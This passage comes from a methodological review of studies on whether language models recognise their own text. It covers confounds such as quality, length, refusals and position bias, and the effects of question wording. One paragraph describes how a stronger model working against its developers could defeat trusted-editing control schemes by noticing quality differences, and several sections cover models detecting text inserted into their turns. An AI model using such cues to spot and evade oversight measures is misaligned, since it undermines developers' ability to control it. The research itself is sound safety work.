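### When recognition and preference agree

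A more direct approach is to ask the evaluator which text is better. St. Amand and colleagues did this for 18 evaluators with almost the same prompts. When shown pairs of texts, evaluators that claimed their own text more often also tended to rate it higher more often. The R² between the two rates was 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the kind of text. When evaluators were shown single texts, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, perhaps partly because those scores cluster around 50%, leaving less variation to compare.

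These correlations fit the quality heuristic, but a model might also favour a text because it recognises it. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to identify their own texts. The rate at which the models preferred their own text in paired comparisons then rose by a median of 25 percentage points, although they hadn't been trained on the preference question. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts written by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. When it later ranked models' answers to a standard set of instructions, Qwen's answers rose by an average of 1.14 places. Training can therefore link recognition to preference, though this doesn't show that the link explains the behaviour of models without such training.

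One possible correction is to subtract the preference rate from the recognition rate. If an evaluator claims its own text in 70% of pairs and rates it better in 68%, the difference is 2 percentage points, and the recognition question has added almost no information beyond the preference question. But the subtraction can also hide real recognition, because a model that recognised its own text and favoured it for that reason would also score near zero. A large difference is good evidence that the evaluator uses something besides quality, but a small one is ambiguous.

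Whether quality is a confound also depends on the claim being tested. In some proposed safety schemes, a weaker but trusted model edits or replaces the output of a stronger model that might be working against its developers. St. Amand and colleagues warn that quality differences alone may be enough to defeat such schemes, because the stronger model could notice that the replacement is worse even if it doesn't recognise its own style.

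### Wrong answers and failed runs

A weaker model sometimes correctly answers a question that a stronger one gets wrong. Elo scores can't capture this, because each model has a single score for all questions. Research on self-preference offers a way to control for correctness on each question.

Many self-preference tests measure how often a judge votes for its own answer on questions it got wrong. But a judge that can't tell which answer is right will vote for its own about half the time without favouring itself. On maths problems that Qwen2.5 3B had got wrong, for example, it gave its own answer an average probability of 48.1%.

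*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) introduces a control for this. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a reference model's better one. It then compares another model's wrong answer to the same question with the same reference answer. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

excess = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for the other model's wrong answer

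Qwen2.5 3B showed no sign of favouring itself on the maths problems, where its excess over the baseline was −1.5 percentage points. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B still had a substantial excess of 20.0 points, down from an original figure of 54.1%. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

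The change was especially large for GPT-4 on the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. When its own summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 gave it a probability of 47% to 49%. It gave other models' worse summaries a higher probability, by 17.8 points on one set of articles and 22.8 points on the other.

These negative figures may partly reflect imperfect matching. The substitute summaries came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and the only requirement was that they lose to the same reference summary, whether narrowly or badly. Still, the matching seems generally reasonable. A judge's overall win rate correlated at 0.85 with the win rates of the models that supplied its substitutes, and using only substitutes from models of similar ability gave consistent results.

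Researchers could use the same control in a recognition test by replacing the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asking the evaluator again which answer it wrote. If it claims the substitute as often as its own answer, it isn't using anything specific to its own text. Even without substitutes, researchers could examine pairs in which the evaluator was wrong and the other model was right. An evaluator using the quality heuristic should score below 50% on these pairs, while one that recognises its own text should score above 50%.

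Success can also make models more likely to claim longer pieces of work as their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models full records of attempts to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and asked whether the attempts were their own. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful attempts more often than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied almost everything, including most of its own successes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' answers mix authorship with credit for the result.

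This success bias can raise or lower a score, depending on the comparison model. Suppose an evaluator solves 70% of the tasks and judges authorship only by whether an answer is correct, claiming every correct answer as its own and rejecting every incorrect one. If the comparison model solves 40%, the evaluator correctly rejects the other 60% of that model's answers, and its balanced accuracy is ½ × (70% + 60%), or 65%. If the comparison model solves 90%, the evaluator's balanced accuracy is ½ × (70% + 10%), or 40%.

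The solution is to compute balanced accuracy separately for successes and failures. An evaluator that labels every success as its own and every failure as another model's then scores 50% on each group. The split doesn't remove subtler differences in quality, since one successful fix can be much neater than another.

### Length

Models differ a lot in how much they write, and length is easy to notice. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct's news summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones and, on one of the two news datasets, 1.6 times as long as GPT-3.5's. The longer its summary was relative to the other, the more strongly the model tended to identify it as its own, with correlations of up to 0.31.

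Ackerman and Panickssery controlled for length by cutting every text to the same number of characters. They made sure none was left uncut, because the model might otherwise have used an abrupt ending to tell two texts apart. The model then lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its own texts from those of other chat models, but could still distinguish them from human ones (see the previous section).

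That is a large effect for a cue with such modest correlations. Cutting also removes the ends of texts, where a model might have a typical way of finishing, and leaves the evaluator less to read, so some of the lost accuracy could have come from lost evidence of style. But Ackerman and Panickssery obtained similar results when they instead selected complete texts that happened to be equally long. That method has a different weakness, since a wordy model's short texts may not be typical of it. The agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that length itself was responsible.

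They reply that using length may reflect self-knowledge, since the chat model used it in the right direction and the base model in the wrong one. The base model did worse on the full news summaries than on the trimmed ones.

Their own data pose a problem for this argument. On the questions about Wikipedia articles, the chat model's answers were typically shorter than the comparison texts, but it still tended to claim the longer text as its own (correlations of 0.20 to 0.63). Its accuracy at telling its answers from human ones rose once all texts were the same length, because length had been leading it to the wrong text. If the model had been using information about how long its answers to such questions tend to be, it would have claimed the shorter text.

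The chat model may have relied on a coarser kind of self-knowledge, that its texts are generally longer than other people's, even where this wasn't true. Or it may have used the quality heuristic, claiming longer texts as its own because it rated them as better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same evaluator some tasks where its texts are longer than the others and some where they are shorter. An evaluator with detailed knowledge of its habits should claim the longer texts in the first group and the shorter texts in the second.

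Researchers can also control length by giving the models a word limit when they write. Davidson and colleagues repeated their test with limits of 100 and 250 words. This produced complete texts of similar length, and the models still favoured the answers of stronger models, so the quality pattern was not just a preference for longer answers. However, the Llama models did better with shorter answers, while Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet did better with longer ones. A limit may change how a model writes as well as how much, so the result may not apply to its ordinary output. Longer answers also strengthened the models' position bias, which can lower accuracy by itself.

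Researchers who want to keep the original texts can compute accuracy separately for pairs in which the evaluator's text is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, then average the two figures. An evaluator that always picks the longer text as its own scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. This works only if there are enough pairs of both kinds, which is unlikely when one model nearly always writes more.

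### Names, opening phrases and refusals

Some texts contain the name of the model that wrote them. A model asked about a childhood memory, for example, may explain that it is Claude, made by Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues searched the answers for the names of models and companies. If any model's answer to a question contained such a name, they dropped that question for every model. This left between 50 and 200 of the 300 questions they had sampled from each model.

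Dropping the whole question keeps the comparison fair, because every model still answers the same set. However, the remaining questions are less likely to be about identity or personal experience, where models may differ most. Replacing each name with a neutral placeholder would keep more questions, but the placeholder would reveal that the author had named a model. St. Amand and colleagues removed model names from the prompts in their chat dataset. This is also necessary, since a user's mention of ChatGPT could suggest an author, but a model can still name itself in its reply. A name isn't always a helpful cue either, because models tend to attribute texts to GPT and Claude.

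A search for names will miss stock phrases. In the answers that Davidson and colleagues collected, Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the question, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a partial refusal before answering. They used GPT-4 to identify answers that contained an introductory remark (a preamble) or a refusal. Here is the accuracy of some of the models on answers of at most 100 words, with the average for all ten calculated from their results.

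| Evaluator | Neither | With a preamble | With a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |
| Average of all ten | 50.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The two models with the most distinctive openings showed the largest gains on answers that had them. They also scored well above 50% on answers with neither cue, but the quality heuristic could explain this, since both were strong models for the time. The average across models on these plainer answers was almost exactly 50%, as expected if the models ranked quality the same way. The table shows only a correlation between the openings and the scores, because questions that provoke refusals may also produce answers that are more distinctive in other ways.

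A direct test is to remove the opening remark from every text that has one and ask the evaluator again. If accuracy falls, the evaluator was using the remark. This may still be real self-knowledge, since a tendency to compliment the user is part of a model's style. But researchers testing whether recognition depends on more than such remarks should remove them, and can also discourage them in advance, as St. Amand and colleagues did for summaries by asking for a single paragraph "with no other text".

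Refusals are harder to remove because they are often the whole answer. When one model refuses a request and the other complies, the evaluator can identify its own answer by predicting whether it would have refused, without recognising its own writing. For the safety-related requests, St. Amand and colleagues told the models to avoid brief refusals, but GPT-OSS 120B still refused most of the requests. It scored much higher on single texts than on pairs in this dataset, a gap they attribute to the refusals. The safest course is to drop a request for all models if any of them refuses, and to report how many requests were dropped. A separate test could use only the requests that every model refused, to measure whether models recognise their own way of refusing.

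### Visible and hidden formatting

Headings, bold type and bulleted lists can identify a model as easily as its opening phrases. Davidson and colleagues often found unusual formatting, preambles or refusals on the questions where models recognised their own answers most accurately, with scores above 90% in some cases. Converting every text to plain text removes most of the formatting, but, like controlling for length, it also removes real habits, so it is worth reporting results with and without the conversion.

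Software can add marks to a text that researchers may not notice. Wang and colleagues saved and reloaded conversations with Inspect, a program for running tests on language models. When Inspect reloaded messages by GPT-5.2, it inserted tags that were visible only in the raw data sent to the evaluator. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its answers, and removing them changed how often it attributed the messages to itself. If nobody had noticed the tags, the results could have looked like evidence that Opus could distinguish GPT-5.2's style from its own.

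An evaluator that relies on a formatting cue won't always mention it, so researchers need to inspect the exact text it receives, including tags, spaces and line breaks. They should also process every text the same way. For example, if the program reloads the comparison texts from a file, it should reload the evaluator's own texts in the same way. Researchers can then test for remaining differences with a simple classifier given only punctuation, spacing and markup. If it identifies the author better than chance, the evaluator could be using the same cues.

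## Wording the question and presenting the text

Studies differ in how they word the question, what context they supply, where in the conversation they put the text, and whether they let the evaluator reason before answering. These choices tend to vary together, so comparing two published studies rarely shows which choice affected the results.

Each choice can change a score by changing the evaluator's ability to tell its own text from other text, or only its readiness to claim a text. In the statistical model from the first section, ability is X, the average gap between the scores of own and comparison texts, and readiness is the threshold above which the evaluator claims a text. Suppose X is 1.5. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the evaluator claims 77% of its own texts and 23% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 77%. If a more cautious wording raises the threshold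 from 0.75 to 2.5, the evaluator claims only 16% of its own texts and under 1% of the others. Its balanced accuracy falls to 58%, although it can tell the texts apart as well as before.

Balanced accuracy therefore protects against a constant answer but not against a badly placed threshold. When a study reports both rates, readers can work out the ability itself:

X = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

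In the pairwise format, the evaluator must pick one of the two texts, so its tendency to claim authorship doesn't affect the score. Position bias aside, a change in pairwise accuracy means the evaluator is telling the texts apart better or worse, or is using a different cue.

### The words of the question

Questions that look equivalent can ask for different things. Bai and colleagues asked, "Did you generate this text?" A model in a new conversation has no record of generating anything, so it could reasonably say no even to text in its own style. In that study, GPT-5 remarked in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. In one version of their test, Ackerman and Panickssery told the evaluator to say yes "if the text seems like something you might have written", which asks only about resemblance. St. Amand and colleagues said that one response was "originally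 produced by you in another conversation", so having no record of writing it is no longer a reason to deny authorship.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on wording. They tested whether models notice text inserted into their side of a conversation. Each conversation was about an everyday choice, such as tea or coffee, on which the model had a stable preference, and the inserted text argued for the other option. The text appeared in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as an earlier reply. In the main results, the model being tested had written the inserted text itself in a separate exchange, so it had to judge whether the text belonged to the current conversation, not which model had written it.

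The default question mentioned that the text might have been tampered with and asked for an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. In this study, a false alarm means the model disowns text it produced, which is the opposite of the term's meaning in the rest of this reference. Most of the other models also had false-alarm rates near zero, though Gemini 3 Flash disowned 7.9% of its own text in one condition.

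Wang and colleagues then tried three other ways of questioning Opus 4.5. The first dropped the mention of tampering and asked, "was every word in your previous turns actually written by you?" This lowered accuracy for every type of insertion. The second explained how insertion works and listed signs to look for, and the third kept the default wording but let the model reason first. These two raised accuracy for every type. For text inserted into the model's reasoning, balanced accuracy was 72% with the default question, 86% with the list of signs and 96% with reasoning. Under the strongest elicitation, the model flagged 95% of these insertions.

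A balanced accuracy of 96% means the model disowned at most 8% of its genuine text, so it wasn't calling everything inserted. If the 95% and the 96% come from the same condition, as seems likely, it disowned about 3%.

The improvement may still be partly a change in how readily the model disowns text. With the default question, Opus 4.5 was so reluctant to do so that its score understates its ability. Suppose its true false-alarm rate was 0.5%, which would produce few or no false alarms in a few hundred trials. X would then be about 2.4, and a better-placed threshold would give a balanced accuracy of 89% without any gain in ability. That is enough to explain the result with the list of signs, but the 96% with reasoning is harder to explain this way.

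Opus 4.5 also flagged 24 to 28 percentage points more of the insertions when the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, warned that some content might not be its own. But in one condition, the warning also made it abandon its own earlier position 12% of the time, up from 1%. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which one of the assistant's replies had been swapped for text from another source, and asked them simply to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's responses mentioned tampering, so a test that relies on models to mention it unprompted will detect almost nothing.

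The best question wording for Wang and colleagues' records of software fixes, described in the previous section, depended on the model. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six models. The neutral question asked whether the model had generated the earlier messages or someone had inserted them.

| Evaluator | No mention of insertion | Neutral question | Signs listed, immediate answer | Tampering named, reasoning first |
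|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 54.3% | 86.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.2% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

Each model had only about 50 software transcripts of its own, so each figure has a margin of error of around eight points. Chance could explain much of the variation in the last two rows, but the swings for the two Opus models are far too large for that. With the neutral question, Opus 4.5 looks good at recognising its own work and Opus 4.6 looks close to guessing. These results reverse when the question mentions tampering and the model can reason before answering.

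Opus 4.6 tended to deny even its own successes, so its result probably reflects its readiness to claim transcripts as well as its ability to recognise them. To score 86.3%, it must have claimed at least 73% of its own transcripts. The question that described tampering most fully therefore also led the model to accept most of its own work.

### What the evaluator knows about the text

Ackerman and Panickssery normally showed Llama 3 8B Instruct the source article and the writing instructions along with each text, so that the model could use more than style, such as which facts it would have chosen for a summary. They also ran the individual format without this context. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 40.6% on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (the XSUM dataset) and from 57.2% to 53.2% on longer news summaries, though the second drop is small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on continuations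 of human-written passages barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%.

A change in the model's overall readiness to answer "Yes" can't explain the large drop, because Ackerman and Panickssery scored only which of the two texts got the higher probability of "Yes". If removing the context had lowered that probability equally for both texts, the same text would still have ranked higher.

The 40.6% result is significantly below 50%, so the model was more inclined to claim the human sentences than its own, which suggests it could tell them apart. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the context had allowed the model to override a misleading first impression of the style. The summaries were only 20 to 30 words long, whereas the continuations were about 400 tokens, which may have given the model enough text to judge the style. The two kinds of text also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would cut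 the continuations to 30 words and repeat the question.

Context can also make a confound worse. An evaluator that sees the article can check whether a summary is accurate and follows the instructions, and so can apply the quality heuristic. When Davidson and colleagues hid the questions behind their texts, many scores moved towards 50%. Running the test both with and without context helps show how much of a score depends on style alone.

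A prompt can also give a list of possible authors as context. In their hint condition, Bai and colleagues told the evaluators that one of ten named models had written the text. Accuracy on the yes/no question improved only minimally, accuracy at naming the author stayed around 10%, and only five models ever correctly named themselves. They conclude that the failures reflect limits of the models rather than of the prompt.

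That conclusion is too strong. The standard naming question already listed the ten models, so the hint added almost nothing to it. The yes/no question is a better test because its standard version named no candidates, and the result there does count against the idea that evaluators failed because they didn't know the alternatives. But the hint added only one sentence and left the question itself unchanged, including its ambiguity about whether a model should claim a text it has no memory of writing.

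The system prompt can also change which text the evaluator treats as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged whether it had written the summaries, both as each character and as its default assistant. The default assistant gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 to having written the pirate's.

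Each character was more likely than any other to claim the summaries it had written. A character's claims depended on whose text it was reading, not just on how readily it claimed text in general. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. G. found that the more uncertain the default assistant was than the character itself when reading the character's text, the less likely the assistant was to claim that text (a correlation of −0.81).

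If "own" means "by the same model", a system prompt that differs between writing and judging can make an evaluator attribute its own text to another source. Differences between models remain, though. When G. and Lindsey gave every model the same character to play, each was still less uncertain about the next token when reading its own text than when reading the others'. The simplest precaution is to keep the same system prompt for both steps. St. Amand and colleagues, for example, left the writing instructions for each kind of text in place when they asked who had written it.

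### Quoted text and the assistant's own turn

When St. Amand and colleagues present a pair of responses as assistant turns, they repeat the user's request so that each response appears as the assistant's answer to it. The table compares this presentation with quoted text, using estimated accuracy against a generator of equal general strength. Twelve evaluators have an estimate for every version. The table shows five of them, and the averages cover all twelve.

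| Evaluator | Pairs, quoted | Pairs, assistant turns | Single text, quoted | Single text, assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 79.2% | 61.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 69.1% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 71.9% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52.4% | 60.1% | 49.3% |
| Average of twelve | 58.1% | 59.8% | 53.7% | 51.6% |

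In pairs, the average hardly changed, but some models changed a lot. Sonnet 4.5 gained 15 points, while Qwen 3.0 80B and Llama 3.1 8B each lost about seven. Since readiness can't affect a choice between two texts, the models must have been using the texts differently. They may have relied less on quality in assistant turns, where accuracy rose by 9 points for every 100 Elo points of advantage, compared with 15 for quoted text, though the figure for quoted text comes from a larger set of evaluators.

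With single texts in the assistant's turn, all twelve evaluators were within five points of chance. This could easily be because they readily claim any text placed there as their own. A reply in the assistant's turn is normally the assistant's own, so it is reasonable to claim it unless something looks wrong. Opus 4.5 showed this tendency in the tampering test, where it claimed all its genuine text and at least 65% of the insertions under the default question. An evaluator that claims nearly everything scores close to 50% even if its few rejections are all correct.

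St. Amand and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the wording also changed. They told the evaluator that it had produced one of the quoted responses in another conversation, but for assistant turns they told it that one response "has been replaced with text generated by a different language model". Under the first wording, the evaluator's task is to find its own text, while the second suggests that someone has interfered with the conversation. Wang and colleagues' results show that a difference like this can matter on its own. A better comparison would use one question that fits both placements, such as "Which of the two responses above did you write?"

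The test should place the text where it would appear in the use that the researcher is concerned about. A model that grades or reviews work usually receives it as quoted text, while a model that might detect changes to its own earlier replies has those replies in its own turns.

### Four kinds of task

Scores also depend on the task that produced the texts. With quoted pairs, St. Amand and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored around 80% or more on all four kinds of text: summaries, chat replies, safety-related answers and code. Most models were less consistent. Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance on several kinds of text. These two were among the models that scored below chance on the safety-related answers, on which most of the reasoning models did best.

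The pattern changed again with single texts. Opus 4.1 did well on three kinds of text but much worse on code, while GPT-4.1 did well on all four. Wang and colleagues found a sharper reversal with their neutral question. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on the software transcripts and 52.3% on everyday chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% and 74.0%. A study that used only one of these kinds of text would therefore rank the two models differently depending on which it used.

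The cause of these differences is hard to identify because the kinds of text differ in more than subject. St. Amand and colleagues asked for very long single-paragraph summaries, self-contained programs and safety-related answers without brief refusals, so length, layout and the scope for differences in quality also varied. Training results suggest that the kinds of text share only some of the useful cues. When the researchers trained three small models to recognise their own text of one kind, accuracy on the other kinds rose on average, but accuracy on code rose less and sometimes fell. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each kind of text, and should not rely on an average over four kinds to predict accuracy on a fifth.

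### Reasoning before answering

Wang and colleagues' test of Opus 4.5 provides the cleanest evidence that reasoning can help, because the model answered the same default question with and without reasoning first. The table of software transcripts provides less clear evidence, because the question that invited reasoning also mentioned tampering, while the neutral question did not.

St. Amand and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning and found that it gave no consistent benefit. In quoted pairs against equally strong generators, Kimi K2 rose from 56.0% to 64.8% with reasoning, but Opus 4.1 fell from 72.2% to 66.7% and Qwen 3.0 80B from 78.4% to 72.1%. On single texts, Kimi K2 gained about five points, Opus 4.1 lost about four and Qwen hardly changed. The pairwise results show that reasoning affected these models' ability to tell texts apart.

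One reason may be that reasoning leads a model to rely on cues it can put into words. In the tampering test, when Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged text inserted into its reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure and only 25% mentioned a difference in voice. The 95% detection rate for this type of insertion is therefore weak evidence that the model knows its own style. A cue that a model can name may also be wrong. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y". The text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study.

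Reasoning can also affect how readily a model claims authorship, as GPT-5's reluctance to do so without certainty suggests. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at greater length about 500-word texts than about 100-word texts and claimed far more of them as its own, but the length of the texts may have caused both changes. Researchers who allow reasoning should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate with and without it, because balanced accuracy alone can't show whether reasoning changed the model's ability to recognise its own text or its readiness to claim authorship.

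### The cost of picking the best wording

Wording strongly affects the results, but trying many versions and reporting only the best one produces apparent recognition even when there is none. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings, each on 200 items, with a model that is guessing. Each score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best wording is expected to score about 56.6%.

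Tested by itself, a score of 56.6% would be significantly above chance at the 5% level (one-sided). The probability that at least one of the 20 wordings passes such a test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The problem is smaller if the model tends to give the same answers whatever the wording, because the scores are then not independent. It also shrinks with more items, and with 2,000 per wording the expected best score is 52.1%.

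Wang and colleagues' results show how much selecting the best wording can matter. They tested six models on three kinds of transcript with four wordings, and averaged over the wordings in their headline figures. Mean balanced accuracy across all 72 results was 56.9%. The best single wording, which listed signs, averaged 60.7%. Choosing the best wording separately for each model and kind of transcript would have raised the average to 64.8%. Some of that last increase would be real, since models respond differently to different questions, but the same data can't show how much.

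The safest approach is to fix the wordings before seeing any results. To find out what a model can do at its best, as in many safety tests, the researcher can search for a strong wording on one set of items and report that wording's score on another. No source article or request should appear in both sets. When there isn't enough data to split, the researcher can randomly swap the "own" and "other" labels, find the best score among all 20 wordings, and repeat this thousands of times. The researcher should then compare the real best score with the best scores from the swapped labels, rather than with 50%.

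The report should include every wording the researcher tried and the range of results. For Opus 4.5 on software transcripts, "52% to 80% across four wordings" is more informative than either number alone. If the wording differs between evaluators, the report should also give their scores on a shared wording, because otherwise the difference in wording may be the only reason two models' scores differ.

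## Order and answer labels when the model chooses between texts

A model choosing between two texts may favour one because it comes first or second (position bias) or because its label is "1" or "A" (label bias). Researchers usually check by asking about each pair twice, swapping the order of the texts. A model that judges only by content picks the same text both times, while one that goes only by position or label gives the same answer both times, such as "1", and so picks a different text.

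In the summary test by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. These rates are averages over two questions: which summary the model wrote, and which was better. If Llama 2's rate was also 89% for the authorship question alone, at most 55.5% of its written answers could be right, because each reversed pair yields one right answer and one wrong one. The study scored probabilities instead of written answers, but a strong position bias brings both measures closer to 50%. Llama 2's failure to distinguish its summaries from other models' may therefore reflect position bias as much as a lack of ability.

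The direction of the bias differs between models. In *Turing Mirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 to judge pairs of short fables in three tasks. GPT-3.5 favoured the first fable, Claude 2 favoured the second, and GPT-4 favoured the second in two of the tasks. Claude 2 had the strongest bias and the overall accuracy closest to 50%.

In the test by Davidson and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B favoured the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias between two answers but strongly favoured the last ones when choosing among three or five. Longer answers strengthened these biases.

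### Position bias in newer models

Recent measurements of position bias range from almost none to very strong. Most come from tests that ask models which of two texts is better, not which one they wrote. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 judge models was from choosing the first answer half the time. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models generally had less bias than small models, but two of the three that the study predicted would stay below 5 points did not.

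A model can have little overall bias towards either position and still change its choice in many pairs when the order is swapped, because it may favour the first text in some pairs and the second in others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on comparisons from political science. In one set, its overall bias was 0.3 percentage points, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs. Repeating identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, so random variation explains few of these reversals. A study should therefore report the reversal rate as well as the overall bias, and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure random variation.

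Recent models can still reverse most of their choices when the two texts are swapped. GPT-5.2 did so in 55.6% of pairs on one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). But *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no position bias in any of eight models on multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. Shuffling the options made the leading models switch between right and wrong answers on only 0.5% to 6.2% of questions.

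The difficulty of the choice may explain much of this difference. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand and compared the answers with teachers' ratings. After the swap, GPT-5.4 mini kept its choice in 96% of the pairs that teachers rated furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. Many self-recognition pairs are probably also hard, because two chat models' answers to one request can be very similar. A model that shows no position bias on exam questions could therefore have a strong one when asked which text it wrote.

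### How the bias changes the score

The effect is easiest to calculate in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 73% and 3 to 95%. Let d be the strength of the evaluator's preference for its own text, whatever causes it, and b its preference for the first slot. The log-odds of choosing the first text are then b + d when the evaluator's own text is first and b − d when it is second. The table shows how often the evaluator picks its own text.

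| Preference for own text (d) | Preference for first slot (b) | Own text first | Own text second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The evaluators in the top two rows are equally good at telling the texts apart, but position bias lowers the average score from 73% to 55%. The biased evaluator ranks below the one in the third row, whose preference for its own text is less than half as strong. Showing both orders prevents position bias from producing a false success, as the last row shows, but it doesn't make the scores of evaluators with different position biases comparable.

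To recover d, the researcher averages the log-odds instead of the percentages:

d = ½ × [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

Here p₁ is the share of trials in which the evaluator chooses its own text when that text is first, and p₂ is the share when it is second. In the second row, the log-odds are 4 and −2, which average 1. Log-odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 73%, the score the evaluator would have had without the bias.

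A study that ran only one order would report 98% or 12% for the same evaluator, depending on which order it used. Using one order more often than the other also distorts the result. If the evaluator's own text came first in 70% of prompts, an evaluator with no recognition and b = 3 would score 68%. Choosing the order of each pair by coin toss removes this systematic advantage but leaves chance imbalances. With 100 prompts, that evaluator's score would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Putting its own text first in exactly half of the prompts reduces the standard deviation to 2.1 points.

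Correcting for order bias matters more when the bias is large. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs written for computer checking. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. The plain average is 77.4% and the log-odds method gives 78.3%, so the correction changes little, although testing only one order would have changed the result a lot. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. Its average of 52.4% looks like guessing, but the log-odds method gives 58.7%.

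In *Turing Mirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used a different correction. They took the accuracy for each slot and subtracted the amount by which the model's rate of choosing that slot exceeded 50%. In their example, a model is right in 70% of the cases where the first fable is correct, but it chooses the first fable in 80% of all cases, so its corrected accuracy is 70% − (80% − 50%), or 40%. With equal numbers of each order, this correction gives the plain average of the accuracies for the two slots. The model in the example must be right in only 10% of the cases where the second fable is correct, and the average of 70% and 10% is also 40%.

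The correction therefore adds nothing to showing both orders, except where models gave unusable answers, and position bias still pulls scores towards 50%. After the correction, GPT-3.5 picked its own fable over a human one 98% of the time and over another model's 81% of the time. GPT-4 picked its own over another model's only 35% of the time. Position bias can't explain a score that far below 50%, because both orders were shown equally often. GPT-4 must have mistaken something in the other models' fables for its own writing.

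### Averaging, discarding and modelling

The simplest remedy is to average the two orders, as Panickssery et al. and St. Amand et al. did. However, choices made by position pull the average towards 50%, and the strength of this pull can differ between comparisons, even for the same evaluator. In the data on model-written and human product descriptions, Żatuchin found that Llama 3.1 70B decided by position in 72% of the pairs that contained its own description, but in only 26% of those that contained another model's. In the averaged results, it therefore chose its own descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models', although it chose its own 1.9 points more often among pairs where it chose the same description in both orders.

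The second figure comes from another remedy, discarding every pair in which the evaluator reversed its choice. Panickssery and colleagues also tried this and still found self-recognition, though the results on their two news datasets then differed more. Discarding these pairs removes the pull towards 50%, but most of the remaining pairs are those whose texts differ most clearly.

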